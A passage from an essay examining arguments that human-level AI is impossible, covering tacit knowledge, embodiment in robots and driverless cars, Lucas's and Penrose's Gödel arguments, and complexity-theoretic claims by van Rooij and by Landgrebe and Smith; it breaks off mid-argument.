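A machine that learns from examples may learn the wrong rule, because the examples may fit more than one. Kambhampati mentions a commercially approved melanoma detection system that was easily misled by surgical ink marks next to harmless moles. Dreyfus worried about the same kind of mistake once neural networks came back into fashion. In *What Computers Still Can't Do*, Dreyfus (1992) regarded the attempt to build minds from rules as over, and argued that a network would generalise as people do only if it shared their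 needs and had a body like theirs. This seems too strong for melanoma detection, since doctors can find the error by testing the system on moles with and without ink, and engineers can add such pictures to the training set. The objection has more force for open-ended behaviour, because nobody can list in advance all the ways a machine might generalise wrongly.

### Self-knowledge as a blueprint

If machines can learn what people cannot explain, builders may wonder whether to use people's explanations. Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, argued in his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson* that these explanations have mostly been a distraction. Researchers repeatedly built in their ideas of how people think, which was satisfying and helped at first, but progress then levelled off. Eventually others overtook them by using search or learning, general methods that kept improving as computers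 became faster. Sutton cites chess, Go, vision and speech recognition. In the 1970s, some speech researchers programmed in what they knew about words, phonemes and the human vocal tract, and they lost to others who relied on statistics.

Polanyi held that people cannot describe much of what they know. Sutton goes further, holding that even the descriptions they can give are a poor basis for designing a machine.

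The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied within days that people were still supplying the ingenuity, only in a different part of the work. For example, people designed the networks that transformed computer vision to assume that an object looks the same wherever it appears in a picture. Kambhampati thinks that contempt for explicit knowledge can become absurd. He cites researchers who trained a system to solve Rubik's cube from billions of examples, although the rules are simple and well known, and he compares this with joining a company and refusing to be told its procedures. These are fair objections to the slogan "never build anything in", but they weaken Sutton's historical claim less. The assumption about pictures is a fact about objects and cameras, and no one found it by asking people how they recognise a cat. Where people have reliable rules, as for Rubik's cube, those rules usually come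 from mathematics or experiment rather than introspection.

Evolution is further evidence that a builder does not need to understand intelligence to produce it. Random variation and selection made human brains without any theory of them. In 1868 Robert MacKenzie, a critic of Darwin, mocked the idea that a perfect machine could be made without knowing how to make it, but the idea accurately describes what happened. This shows only that ignorance is no barrier in principle. Evolution took hundreds of millions of years to get from the first nervous systems to people, and it worked on living animals in a real environment, so it does not show that engineers can do the same at an affordable cost.

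In 1950, Turing suggested building a program like a child's mind and educating it. He expected its teacher to be largely ignorant of what was going on inside.

### Tacit knowledge in machines

Denning accepts that neural networks acquire a kind of tacit knowledge of their own. "Machines cannot read our tacit knowledge and we cannot read theirs," he writes. Lowney similarly argues that programmers cannot directly interpret the workings of the "hidden layers" between a network's input and output, much as Polanyi's clues escape the person who uses them.

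If a network can hold knowledge that nobody articulated, then machines can acquire knowledge that people cannot put into words, which is awkward for Denning. He can still say that machine tacit knowledge differs from the human kind, but he then needs a separate argument that the difference makes machines worse at something.

Research has begun to reduce this opacity. In 2025 Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One set of internal features estimated the sum, another computed its last digit, 5, and the model combined the two to get 95. Asked how it had done this, the model described the method children learn at school, adding 6 and 9 and carrying the one. Its explanation was as unreliable as those that Nisbett and Wilson collected from people. But the researchers could inspect the model's features and change them to see what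 happened, which is far harder to do with a brain. They reported that their methods captured only a fraction of the model's computation. Even so, Denning's "uncrossable divide" is too pessimistic.

### What recorded data may leave out

A stronger version of the argument remains plausible. A machine can learn what people cannot explain only if the knowledge leaves enough of a trace in something the machine can learn from, and some knowledge may leave too little in text, pictures and video. Perhaps only someone who practises with a body, or belongs to a society, can acquire it.

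Harry Collins, a sociologist who has studied physicists since the 1970s, has done most to separate these possibilities. Collins, in *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, insists on three kinds of tacit knowledge, which Chicago Reference defines briefly:

- *Relational* tacit knowledge is what people could describe if someone took the trouble. In his first paper, in 1974, Collins reported that no laboratory he studied had managed to build a new type of laser from published articles alone. The successful ones had been in personal contact with people who had already built one.
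- *Somatic* tacit knowledge is what the body can do and its owner cannot describe, such as balancing on a bicycle.
- *Collective* tacit knowledge belongs to a society, like the rules of a language or the unspoken conventions of traffic.

Relational knowledge presents no obstacle to machines in principle. Collins thinks the same of somatic knowledge, because he regards the body as a kind of machine whose workings science can make explicit. He sees an obstacle only in collective knowledge. Lowney objects that this concedes too much, since Polanyi held that bodily skill cannot be reduced to a physical description either. But Lowney accepts that machines may come to perform such skills, so he and Collins disagree about what that success would mean.

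### Bodies and robots

Machines have nevertheless lagged most visibly in somatic knowledge. The roboticist Hans Moravec wrote in 1988 that it was comparatively easy to make computers perform like adults on intelligence tests or at draughts, and difficult or impossible to give them the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. He attributed this contrast, now known as Moravec's paradox, to evolution. Natural selection has been improving sight and movement for hundreds of millions of years, whereas abstract reasoning is recent and probably much less refined. People misjudge which tasks are hard because they notice the effort of reasoning but overlook the enormous amount of unconscious work involved in picking up a cup.

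Another, simpler explanation is that people write a great deal and record almost nothing of what their hands feel. The roboticist Ken Goldberg estimated in 2025 that a person would need about 100,000 years to read the text used to train a large language model. In the same year, the robotics company Generalist AI announced that it had collected 270,000 hours, or about 31 years, of data on handling objects, which it considered an exceptionally large amount.

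People may know what to do and still be unable to do it. The engineer Destin Sandlin learned to ride a bicycle whose front wheel turned left when he turned the handlebars right. He understood the change perfectly but needed eight months of practice. Denning uses the case to show how common sense overlooks embodied knowledge. The case does show that description cannot replace practice, but robots can practise too.

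The American company Physical Intelligence reported in April 2025 that a robot could tidy kitchens and bedrooms in homes that were not in its training data. The company had trained the robot's model on about 400 hours of recordings from mobile robots in some 100 homes, and on data from other robots and the web. That November it described a successor that also learned from its own attempts and from human corrections. On some of the hardest tasks, this practice more than doubled successful completions per hour and roughly halved the failure rate. One robot made espresso drinks for 13 hours. These are the company's own results on tasks it chose.

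Results from an open competition were less impressive. The 2025 BEHAVIOR Challenge set 50 household tasks in a simulated home and supplied 10,000 human demonstrations. The winning system scored 26%, including partial credit for tasks it did not finish.

Robots have improved much faster at running than at housework. In April 2025 the fastest humanoid robot in a Beijing half-marathon took 2 hours and 40 minutes. A year later, a robot from the Chinese phone maker Honor finished in 50 minutes and 26 seconds, about seven minutes faster than the human world record. Part of the reason may be that engineers can simulate a running machine well enough for it to practise millions of strides on a computer, but have much more difficulty simulating a damp shirt. If so, a shortage of useful experience is holding household robots back, rather than the lack of a biological body, and there is no obvious reason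 why that shortage must last.

### Membership of a society

To ride a bicycle in traffic, a cyclist has to balance and also understand conventions that vary from place to place and that nobody could describe from moment to moment. Knowledge Problem (2010), a blog that discussed Collins's book when it appeared, called these conventions "unknowable to any entity but humans". Lowney reports that both Dreyfus and Collins expected that computers would never drive in traffic, Dreyfus because driving is a bodily skill and Collins because it is a social one.

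Driverless taxis can now drive in traffic, a skill that people have but cannot explain. In 2025 Kristofer Kusano, John Scanlon and colleagues at Waymo, which runs the largest American fleet, analysed 56.7 million miles driven without a human at the wheel. Compared with human drivers in the same areas, the cars had 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 82% fewer that injured cyclists or motorcyclists. Waymo's own staff did the analysis, and the cars operate only in areas the company has prepared for. The cars can also request advice from people in a remote centre. When a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025 turned off traffic lights across the city, so many cars requested confirmation at once that replies were delayed, and some cars blocked the streets. Human drivers had to improvise too, but they could make eye contact with one another. So a machine can follow most traffic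 conventions without belonging to the society that made them, but it still has difficulty in unusual situations, where people negotiate.

Collins's original position on language has become harder to defend. In one example, which Lowney discusses, he said that a computer cannot tell when a writer has misspelled a word on purpose, because that requires understanding the social context. Chatbots now usually can. But Collins claimed only that machines had not acquired collective knowledge, not that they never could. He said they would have to pass a demanding Turing test to show that they had. In a 2024 paper he grants that language models have made startling progress, but argues that learning from the internet is still not the same as socialisation. He thinks models produce fabrications as fluently as facts because they have not had the kind of upbringing that gives people their moral understanding.

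Collins and Thorne, in *Large language models and scientific discourse*, discuss a 2014 study in which gravitational-wave physicists explained how they had decided to ignore a fringe paper in their field. As *Where Polanyi Meets Galois* (2026) summarises the argument, such decisions rest on collective tacit knowledge that forms in conversation within small, closed groups of experts, and language models cannot currently access it. Collins and Thorne add that much of the models' apparent progress comes from people writing down and formalising more of what they say, so the intelligence remains human.

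The philosopher Céline Budding defends the opposite view of language models, using Martin Davies's definition of tacit knowledge. Davies held that a system tacitly knows a rule if the same internal state helps cause its response in every case the rule covers. A system that stored a separate answer for each case would not qualify. Davies denied that neural networks could meet this condition, but Budding argues that language models can. She and Collins could both be right, because a model might have tacit knowledge of grammar in Davies's sense and still know nothing of what gravitational-wave physicists say to each other in informal conversation.

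An outsider with a physics degree would not know it either, so the example is good evidence that published text leaves things out but weaker evidence that people and machines differ. A doctoral student acquires the knowledge through years of discussions with other researchers. A model given transcripts of those discussions would acquire some of it, though it would have no reputation to lose by backing the wrong paper.

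## The argument from Gödel's theorem

The most famous attempt to prove that machines must fall short of people comes from mathematics, which seems far removed from tacit knowledge because a mathematician can write down every step of a proof. In 1931 the logician Kurt Gödel showed that no fixed set of axioms and rules can prove every truth of arithmetic without also proving falsehoods. Some philosophers and scientists have concluded that people can do something no computer can, because people can apparently see truths that the rules cannot prove.

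### What Gödel proved

A formal system consists of axioms and mechanical rules for deriving theorems from them. One axiom of Peano Arithmetic, the standard system for whole numbers, is that *x* + (*y* + 1) = (*x* + *y*) + 1. A computer can check whether a proposed proof follows the rules. A system is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation. It is complete if, for every statement in its language, it proves one or the other. As the Harvard philosopher Peter Koellner (2018) notes in *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, I*, Euclidean geometry has a complete set of axioms. Gödel's first incompleteness theorem implies that arithmetic does not. Slightly simplified, the theorem is that if *F* is a consistent formal system that covers basic arithmetic and has axioms that a computer can recognise, then there is a true sentence of arithmetic, *G*, that *F*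 cannot prove.

To construct *G*, Gödel gave every sentence and every proof a code number, much as a computer stores text as numbers. "Number *p* codes a proof of the sentence with number *n*" then becomes a statement of arithmetic, which *F* can check by calculation. The remaining difficulty is to make a sentence refer to itself. Gödel did this by having the sentence describe how to build a sentence, in such a way that anyone who follows the description ends up with the original. An English version, adapted from the philosopher W. V. Quine, works in the same way:

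"Yields an unprovable sentence when preceded by its own quotation" yields an unprovable sentence when preceded by its own quotation.

Writing the quoted phrase in quotation marks and then again without them reproduces the whole sentence, so the sentence states that it is itself unprovable. *G* does the same with code numbers instead of quotation marks, and is true exactly when *F* does not prove it.

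Suppose *F* proved *G*. Some number would code the proof, and *F* could prove that it does, and so prove that *G* is provable in *F*. But that statement is the negation of *G*, so *F* would be inconsistent. Therefore, if *F* is consistent, it does not prove *G*. This is what *G* states, so *G* is true.

This reasoning is elementary enough to formalize in *F*, so *F* can prove "if *F* is consistent, then *G*". If *F* could also prove its own consistency, it could prove *G*, which is impossible if *F* is consistent. So a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

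### Lucas's argument

The Oxford philosopher John Lucas (1961), in *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, argued from the first theorem that no machine can be a complete model of the mind:

1. A machine that follows definite rules corresponds to a formal system *F*, whose theorems are the statements that the machine can produce as true.
2. If *F* is consistent and covers arithmetic, it has a Gödel sentence *G* that the machine cannot produce as true.
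3. A person can follow Gödel's reasoning and see that *G* is true.
4. So a person can do something that this machine cannot.
5. The same holds for every machine, so no machine can do everything that a mind can.

An engineer might respond by adding *G* to the machine's axioms, but the new machine corresponds to a new system with its own Gödel sentence. Lucas also considers a machine that keeps adding Gödel sentences forever. It still works by a finite rule, so Gödel's method applies to the rule and produces another sentence that the machine cannot prove. He compares the dispute to a game in which the mechanist must first name a particular machine, and the person then finds a sentence that machine cannot prove. Lucas therefore does not need a single sentence that works against every machine.

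Turing had discussed this argument in 1950 as the "mathematical objection". He accepted that any particular machine has limits, but replied that nobody had proved that the human intellect is free of them. People often answer questions wrongly themselves, he argued, so they have little reason to feel superior when a machine does. He added that outdoing one machine is only a "petty triumph", since another machine may be cleverer.

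Lucas answers that the size of the triumph is irrelevant, because he wants to know whether minds and machines are the same, not which is better. This answers Turing's last remark but not the demand for a proof that people lack the machine's limitation. For that, Lucas has to rely on his third step.

### Knowing that the system is consistent

Gödel's reasoning establishes only that *G* is true *if F is consistent*. The machine can prove that too. To assert *G* itself, a person must know that *F* is consistent, which the theorem does not show.

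The philosopher Hilary Putnam made this objection in 1960, before Lucas's paper appeared. *Gödel's incompleteness theorem and the Anti-Mechanist Argument* (2019) recounts that Putnam was responding to an earlier argument by Ernest Nagel and James Newman, which Gödel had also criticised. Putnam observed that, given a complicated machine, he can prove that if the machine is consistent, then *G* is true, but the machine can prove this too. To prove *G* itself, he would have to prove that the machine is consistent, and he is unlikely to be able to do so if it is very complicated.

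Koellner gives an example of how hard it can be to know whether a formal system is consistent. The Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, is equivalent to a statement that no whole number has a certain property, which a computer can check for any given number. Adding the hypothesis to Peano Arithmetic as an axiom produces a system that is consistent only if the hypothesis is true. If the hypothesis is false, some number is a counterexample, and Peano Arithmetic can verify it, so the new system is inconsistent. If the hypothesis is true, the new system contains only truths and is therefore consistent. Anyone who knew whether this system is consistent would know whether the Riemann hypothesis is true, a question that carries a million-dollar prize. A person who could recognise every consistent system could settle every question of this form. No machine can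 do that, but an argument that assumes people can already assumes what Lucas set out to prove.

Lucas anticipated the problem. He claims only that people can reasonably assert their own consistency, not that they can judge the consistency of any system. He points out that an inconsistent system proves every statement, whereas people are selective about what they accept. In his view, people's contradictions are mistakes, like a machine's occasional malfunctions, and people withdraw them when they discover them. Although no consistent system can formally prove its own consistency, he thinks a mind may have good informal reasons to believe in its own.

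Some of this is persuasive, since people who contradict themselves do not go on to assert that 2 + 2 = 5. But people can resolve to correct their contradictions without knowing that none remain. Gottlob Frege built arithmetic on axioms that he took to be laws of logic, and in 1902 Bertrand Russell wrote to him with a contradiction that followed from them. Lucas mentions the failure of early set theory and concedes that nobody can completely rule out a similar discovery about arithmetic.

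The comparison is also unequal if the person may rely on informal and fallible reasons while the machine must give formal proofs. In a 1951 passage that Rapaport (2022) quotes in *Will AI Succeed?*, Turing suggested that a mathematician's mistakes are an unavoidable result of the power to hit on entirely new methods. A machine allowed to reason in the same informal and fallible way could also guess that it is consistent and assert *G*.

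Lucas replies that a fallible but self-correcting machine would still be subject to Gödel's results. Putnam disagrees in *Shadows of the mind* (1995), his review of Penrose's book of that name, arguing that some programs can revise their conclusions about what they have proved and that Gödel's theorem does not apply to such programs. *Incompleteness for stably computable formal systems* (2022) extends the incompleteness results to some systems that revise their output, so Lucas's position is stronger than Putnam's remark suggests. But to assert the unprovable truth about such a machine, a person must still know that its eventual output will be consistent.

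### Knowing which system one is

The argument shows that *people* are not machines only if *F* is the system that would describe the person's own reasoning, which places a second demand on self-knowledge. In *God, the Devil, and Gödel* (1967), Paul Benacerraf argued that Lucas's reasoning leaves open that a person is a machine but cannot know which one. He remarked that such a person could never obey Socrates' instruction to know thyself.

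This would not be surprising, since people who cannot say how they remembered an uncle's surname are unlikely to discover by introspection all the rules behind their mathematics. Brain research could perhaps reveal them. But the philosopher David Chalmers (1995), in *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics*, points out that this would not help Penrose, who defends a later version of Lucas's argument, because the evidence would come from outside the system. The same objection applies to Lucas. Suppose neuroscientists give a woman a description of her own program and good evidence that it is consistent. She may then reasonably believe its Gödel sentence. But a machine given the same description and evidence could draw the same conclusion without contradicting Gödel, since it would be using information that its original axioms did not contain. Stewart Shapiro (2006), in *The Lucas-Penrose Thesis*,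 likewise argues that if someone's idealised self is a particular machine, they cannot prove this with mathematical certainty but may have very good inductive evidence for it.

In *Artificial Intelligence's Homunculus Problem*, William Dembski argues that AI is unlikely ever to match human intelligence, because it solves specific problems and nobody has found a master program to choose the right method for each new situation. He nevertheless finds Lucas's Gödel argument unpersuasive. He notes that when people find Gödel sentences, they find them for systems whose logical structure they can inspect from outside, and computers can do that too. People cannot inspect their own minds in the same way, so their success with other systems reveals no ability that computers lack.

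Penrose tried to close this gap. He had revived Lucas's argument in 1989, and in *Shadows of the Mind* (1994) he argued that mathematicians do not discover truths by following a procedure they could know to be sound, meaning one that yields only truths. Chalmers and Putnam both agree that if people are a sound system *F*, they cannot establish that *F* is sound. Penrose then had to rule out that mathematicians follow a sound procedure without being able to know that it is sound. He argued that they could examine its axioms and rules one by one, would see that each axiom is true, and would surely not rely on a rule they found "fundamentally dubious".

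Putnam objects that this works only for rules simple enough to understand. A program that simulated an idealised mathematician might be as long as the New York telephone directory. Mathematicians could justify every principle they consciously use and still be unable to tell whether the program as a whole produces only correct results. Chalmers makes a similar point about neural networks. Every program that accepts or rejects mathematical statements corresponds to a set of axioms and rules, but a single "rule" may be as complicated as the whole network, so nobody could tell whether it is valid by looking at it. This is a serious gap in Penrose's argument, which depends on people having insight into their own reasoning.

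### Gödel's own conclusion

Gödel drew a weaker conclusion than Lucas, in a lecture at Brown University on 26 December 1951. It concerns an idealised mathematician, who has unlimited time and memory and never ends up with a false result. Gödel held that at least one of two things must be true:

- No machine can produce exactly the statements that this idealised mathematician can prove.
- There are mathematical truths that the idealised mathematician can never prove.

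To prove this, suppose the first alternative is false, so that some system *F* produces exactly what the mathematician can prove. Since the mathematician proves only truths, *F* is consistent, and its Gödel sentence *G* is true but not provable in *F*. But *F* produces everything the mathematician can prove, so the mathematician cannot prove *G* either. The mathematician also cannot prove the negation of *G*, because it is false. *G* is therefore a truth that no human can prove.

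Gödel believed the first alternative and expected somebody to prove it one day, but he did not think he had done so. He acknowledged that the mind might be equivalent to a machine "unable to completely understand its own functioning". People would then mistake their lack of self-understanding for a sign that the mind is inexhaustible. That would explain why Lucas's argument is so attractive even if it is wrong. A person can always step outside a given system and see something it misses, and can easily suppose that this would also work for the system they are in.

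Koellner makes this discussion precise. He uses a formal framework with axioms for arithmetic, truth and "absolute provability", meaning what the idealised mathematician can prove. He is deliberately generous to Lucas and Penrose. In his framework the idealised mathematician knows all the truths of elementary logic, including those with more symbols than there are particles in the observable universe, and anything the mathematician can prove, the mathematician can also prove to be provable. Gödel's disjunction is a theorem in this framework. To find out whether the first alternative is one too, Koellner distinguishes three claims:

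| Claim | Compatible with the framework? |
|---|---|
| Some machine produces exactly what the idealised mind can prove. | Yes (William Reinhardt, 1985) |
| The idealised mind knows that some machine does this. | Yes (Timothy Carlson, 2000) |
| There is a particular machine that the idealised mind knows to be the one. | No (Reinhardt, 1985) |

The last two claims sound alike but differ greatly. Someone can know that one of the tickets in a raffle will win without knowing which one. Similarly, the idealised mind could know that it is a machine but be unable to know which machine it is. Koellner suggests that people who overlooked this distinction may have mistaken a proof that nobody can know which machine they are for a proof that nobody is a machine.

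His results show that nobody can refute the idea that people are machines from these assumptions alone, but they do not show that the idea is true. Koellner finds no further assumption in the arguments of Lucas and the early Penrose that would help refute it. A new argument would need a stronger premise about the mind, and its defenders would have to explain how they know it is true.

### Penrose's second argument

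Penrose had a second argument in *Shadows of the Mind*, which does not require anyone to inspect *F*. Most reviewers overlooked it. Chalmers, who did not, thought it much better than the first. In simplified form it goes:

1. Suppose that *F* captures all the methods of proof that I could ever use. In short, "I am *F*."
2. My methods are sound, so on this supposition *F* is sound. It remains sound if I add the statement "I am *F*" as an extra axiom. Call the enlarged system *F′*.
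3. Therefore the Gödel sentence of *F′* is true.
4. *F′* cannot prove this sentence.
5. But I have just derived it from the supposition that I am *F*, and *F′* should be able to prove whatever I can derive from that supposition.
6. This is a contradiction, so I am not *F*. The same reasoning applies to any other formal system.

Chalmers traced the problem to the claim in the second step that "my methods are sound". With help from Daryl McCullough, he showed that this claim leads to a contradiction even without the assumption that the mind is a machine. Suppose a woman can do arithmetic, reason logically and recognise her own beliefs, and is certain that she never believes a contradiction. Using Gödel's method, she constructs a sentence *S* equivalent to "I do not believe *S*". She reasons that if she believed *S*, she would believe that she does not believe it. She would also recognise that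 she does, so she would believe a contradiction. Since she is certain that she never does that, she concludes that she does not believe *S*. But this is what *S* states, so she has proved *S* and now believes it, which by her own reasoning means that she believes a contradiction.

This reasoning does not depend on her being a computer. Chalmers therefore concludes that Penrose rejected the wrong assumption. People may be sound, but they cannot know it with the certainty that the argument requires.

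Penrose (1996) replies that a person can consistently trust their own methods if the trust covers only statements that a particular computation will never stop. The Gödel sentence of *F′* is such a statement, but for a mind that is not a computer, a sentence like *S* is not, so Chalmers's paradox does not arise. This is a fair answer to the contradiction as Chalmers presented it. However, the restriction applies to what the mathematician finally asserts. In reaching that assertion, the mathematician still reasons about whether everything derivable from "I am *F*" is true, including this very derivation.

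Reasoning of that kind easily produces paradoxes like "This sentence is false." Koellner's second paper of 2018, *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, II*, examines Penrose's argument in a system designed to handle such reasoning safely. In that system, the argument is invalid, and neither of Gödel's two alternatives can be proved or refuted. *Penrose New Argument and Paradox* reports that no consistent theory allows a straightforward version of the argument. It constructs a theory in which Penrose's general strategy succeeds, but considers the result implausible because it depends on a pathological feature of that theory. So Penrose's second argument is harder to dismiss than Lucas's, but nobody has yet turned it into a convincing proof.

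### What would follow in practice

Even if Lucas was right, machines would fall short on one kind of task, asserting their own Gödel sentences. This would not stop them from diagnosing diseases, writing programs or proving any of the theorems in today's textbooks. Lucas himself expects machines to outdo human minds in many respects, and describes the question they cannot answer as "niggling, even trivial".

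A different machine can often answer the question. Peano Arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency, but second-order arithmetic, a stronger system, can prove it, and third-order arithmetic can prove the consistency of second-order arithmetic. Mathematicians get past the limits of a system in the same way, by adopting stronger axioms. *Goedel's Incompleteness Theorem* (2021) separates the choice of assumptions from the proofs that follow, and finds no reason why a machine could not make such choices fallibly, as people do. Machines can also check the reasoning in Gödel's proof, and in 1986 Natarajan Shankar used a computer program to check a complete proof of the first theorem.

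Some truths that a formal system cannot prove are natural mathematical statements rather than artificial sentences about the system's own proofs. In 1977 Jeff Paris and Leo Harrington found one about finite sets that Peano Arithmetic cannot prove. Mathematicians know it is true because they can prove it in set theory, but a computer that has the axioms of set theory can prove it too.

The theorem also concerns what a system could produce with unlimited time, whereas people will only ever prove a finite number of theorems. For any finite list of statements, there is a program that prints it, so Gödel's theorem by itself cannot show that any mathematical result people will actually reach is beyond every machine. Finding that program in advance might be extremely difficult, but that difficulty is the subject of proofs about how much computation a task requires.

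Lucas and Penrose do not rule out artificial minds. Penrose thinks the brain uses a physical process that no computer can simulate, and he looks for it in quantum physics. If he is right, engineers might one day build a device that uses the same process. Lucas allows that a complicated enough construction might develop a mind of its own and answer Gödel's question correctly, though he would then no longer call it a machine.

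## Claims that human-level AI is computationally out of reach

A program that matches people could exist and still be out of reach if nobody has a practical way to find it. Two arguments of this kind have attracted attention. The cognitive scientist Iris van Rooij and her colleagues argue that a machine would need an astronomical amount of computation to learn human-like behaviour from examples. Jobst Landgrebe, who founded a German AI company, and the philosopher Barry Smith argue that nobody can obtain a mathematical model of a mind good enough to run on a computer. Unlike arguments from Gödel's theorem, neither argument assumes that people can see truths that machines cannot prove.

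### Worst cases and typical cases

Van Rooij's argument depends on how quickly the work needed to solve a problem grows with its size. Suppose a driver wants the shortest round trip through ten towns. There are 181,440 possible routes, and a computer can check them all in an instant. With 20 towns there are about 6 × 10¹⁶ routes, which would take nearly two years to check at a billion routes a second. With 30 towns, checking every route at that speed would take about 140 trillion years.

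Some methods are faster than checking every route, but no known method is fast for every arrangement of towns. ("Fast" means that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of towns, such as *n*³, whereas 2ⁿ eventually outgrows every such power.) This "travelling salesman problem" is NP-hard, which means that a fast method for every case would also provide fast methods for thousands of other problems for which researchers have found none. Most computer scientists believe that no such method exists, though nobody has proved it, so they call the problem intractable.

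But the intractability of the general problem concerns its worst cases, and does not by itself make any particular map hard. If the towns lie on a circle, the shortest route is to drive round it. Real maps are less regular, but they also have structure that a program can exploit. In 2009 David Applegate and colleagues published a proof that a particular route through 85,900 points on a computer chip was the shortest.

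### Learning to behave like a person

Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who tries to build a human-like AI from examples of human behaviour. They let her have perfect data and any learning method, present or future. They also assume that human thinking is a form of computation, so a suitable program exists. Her problem, which they call AI-by-Learning, has four parts:

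- A situation *s* is a string of up to *n* binary digits that encodes everything relevant, such as a conversation so far. A behaviour *b* is also a string of digits.
- A distribution *D* describes which situations occur and how people behave in them. Dr Ingenia can draw pairs (*s*, *b*) from it.
- Out of the set *B* of all possible behaviours, a smaller set *B*ₛ counts as human-like in situation *s*.
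- She must find a program, no longer than a fixed limit *K*, that chooses a human-like behaviour with a probability of at least |*B*ₛ|/|*B*| + ε(*n*).

The fraction |*B*ₛ|/|*B*| is the success rate of a random choice. If 10 out of 1,000 possible behaviours are human-like, a random choice succeeds 1% of the time, and a program that succeeds 1.1% of the time might be good enough. The margin ε(*n*) can shrink as situations get longer, but it must eventually stay above 1/*n*ᵈ for some fixed *d*. Dr Ingenia's method may also fail on most attempts, if its chance of success meets the same condition. Van Rooij and colleagues set this standard very low on purpose, because if even a slight resemblance to human behaviour is intractable, a close one must be too.

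Their proof relies on another problem, Perfect-vs-Chance. Someone supplies strings, each with a label of 0 or 1, and promises that one of two things is true: either some short, fast program predicts every label, or no short program does noticeably better than tossing a coin. The task is to find out which. This sounds easy, but labels that depend on a secret key can look like coin tosses to anyone who lacks the key. Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that the problem is NP-hard. The argument then runs:

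1. Suppose that some fast method *M* solves AI-by-Learning.
2. Take any case of Perfect-vs-Chance. Treat its strings as situations and its labels as behaviours, so that a random choice is right half the time.
3. Run *M* several times, test each resulting program on fresh examples, and keep the best one.
4. If a perfect program exists, *M* will very probably have found one that clearly beats chance. If no program beats chance, *M* cannot have found one.
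5. The test therefore shows which case holds, so *M* provides a fast solution to an NP-hard problem.

Van Rooij and colleagues consider such a solution impossible, so they conclude that *M* cannot exist. They expect any AI system that companies build in the next few decades to be a "decoy" that seems human-like only until someone tests it rigorously. In ScienceBlog's *Team claims human-level AI is impossible*, Olivia Guest goes further, saying there will "never be enough computing power" to create AGI through machine learning.

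### Guerzhoy's objection

The second step of the proof requires *M* to work on whatever distribution a case of Perfect-vs-Chance contains, while Dr Ingenia needs only a method that works on human behaviour. Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, considers this mismatch the central flaw. Van Rooij and colleagues introduce *D* as the way people behave, but in their proof it stands for any distribution from which a computer can quickly draw examples. So they have proved only that no fast method can learn every pattern that a short program could produce, which computer scientists have known in general terms since the 1980s.

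To show how much this matters, Guerzhoy replaces human behaviour with the labels of the photographs in ImageNet, a large collection used to train and test image recognition. The same proof would then show that learning to classify these photographs is intractable, but Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton trained a network to do this in 2012. To rule out the reply that they succeeded at an intractable task by luck, Guerzhoy adds a trivial task, telling bright pictures from dark ones, which the proof would also show to be intractable. These examples are a decisive objection to the theorem as a claim about human behaviour.

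Van Rooij considers it significant that the proof covers only distributions that a computer can sample quickly. Guerzhoy answers that this restriction excludes too little. Human chess moves obey the rules of chess, for example, and a learning method can exploit such regularities. The network that learned ImageNet succeeded partly because its design suited natural images. No one has proved that a design suited to human behaviour as a whole is impossible to find, though perhaps nobody will ever find one.

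A better defence starts from van Rooij and colleagues' point that a person with pen and paper can in principle carry out any computation, so human behaviour might include some of the hard cases. Guerzhoy doubts that people carry out arbitrary computations in practice, given how little they can hold in mind. A machine can also learn from any intermediate steps they write down, and if the examples leave those steps out, the problem may become unnatural. For example, if a woman encrypts her letters with a secret random key, no machine could learn to predict the encrypted text, but neither could another person, and nobody would think that person less intelligent for it.

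Van Rooij and colleagues claim that existing systems fail even the low standard for human-likeness, and cite rigorous tests in which the systems behave unlike people. These tests show that the systems are imperfect imitators, but the standard only requires them to do better than chance. Language models do so by a wide margin, because a random string of characters is almost never a sensible reply to a question. The paper also predicts that AI will be wrong in "exponentially many situations", but a system can make that many errors and still be highly accurate. There are about 10³⁰ strings of 100 binary digits, so a system that is right about 99% of them is still wrong about 10²⁸.

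Success with today's conversations does not refute the theorem, because the theorem concerns how the difficulty grows as situations get larger. For the same reason, the theorem does not establish whether the difficulty becomes unmanageable in situations of the size people actually face.

Guerzhoy does not claim that human behaviour is easy to learn, and he agrees that nobody has proved that AGI is inevitable. Van Rooij and colleagues are right to criticise companies for calling it inevitable, since no company has a method that is certain to work. However, a forecast that AGI is *likely* needs evidence but does not need proof that a method will work.

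### Children, evolution and chess

Children learn much of their behaviour from the people around them without astronomical resources. If no feasible method could learn human behaviour from examples, children could not do so either. The argument would rule out children even if evolution gave them a head start, in the form of brains that suit the task, because its hypothetical engineer, Dr Ingenia, may use any conceivable method, including one with the same head start.

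The theorem does not apply directly to evolution, which had no examples of human behaviour to copy and kept whatever survived and reproduced. For the same reason, it does not apply to an engineer who rewards a machine for success instead of training it to imitate people.

It also does not prevent machines from surpassing people. If *D* describes how people play chess, a program that always found stronger moves than any person would consider would win every game but fail to imitate human play. A machine can reach a human level of performance without behaving like a human, although van Rooij and colleagues write of "human(-like or -level)" cognition as if the two went together.

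### Minds as complex systems

Landgrebe and Smith present an obstacle that does not depend on counting computational steps. Landgrebe and Smith (2022), in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, argue that AGI is impossible "for mathematical reasons", and Landgrebe and Smith (2025) left the core argument unchanged in the book's second edition. In outline:

1. Computers run algorithms, and algorithms implement mathematical models.
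2. Human intelligence is the product of a complex system, and people use it in surroundings that are also complex.
3. Nobody can obtain a model of a complex system that is accurate enough to reproduce its behaviour.
4. Therefore no computer can reproduce human intelligence.

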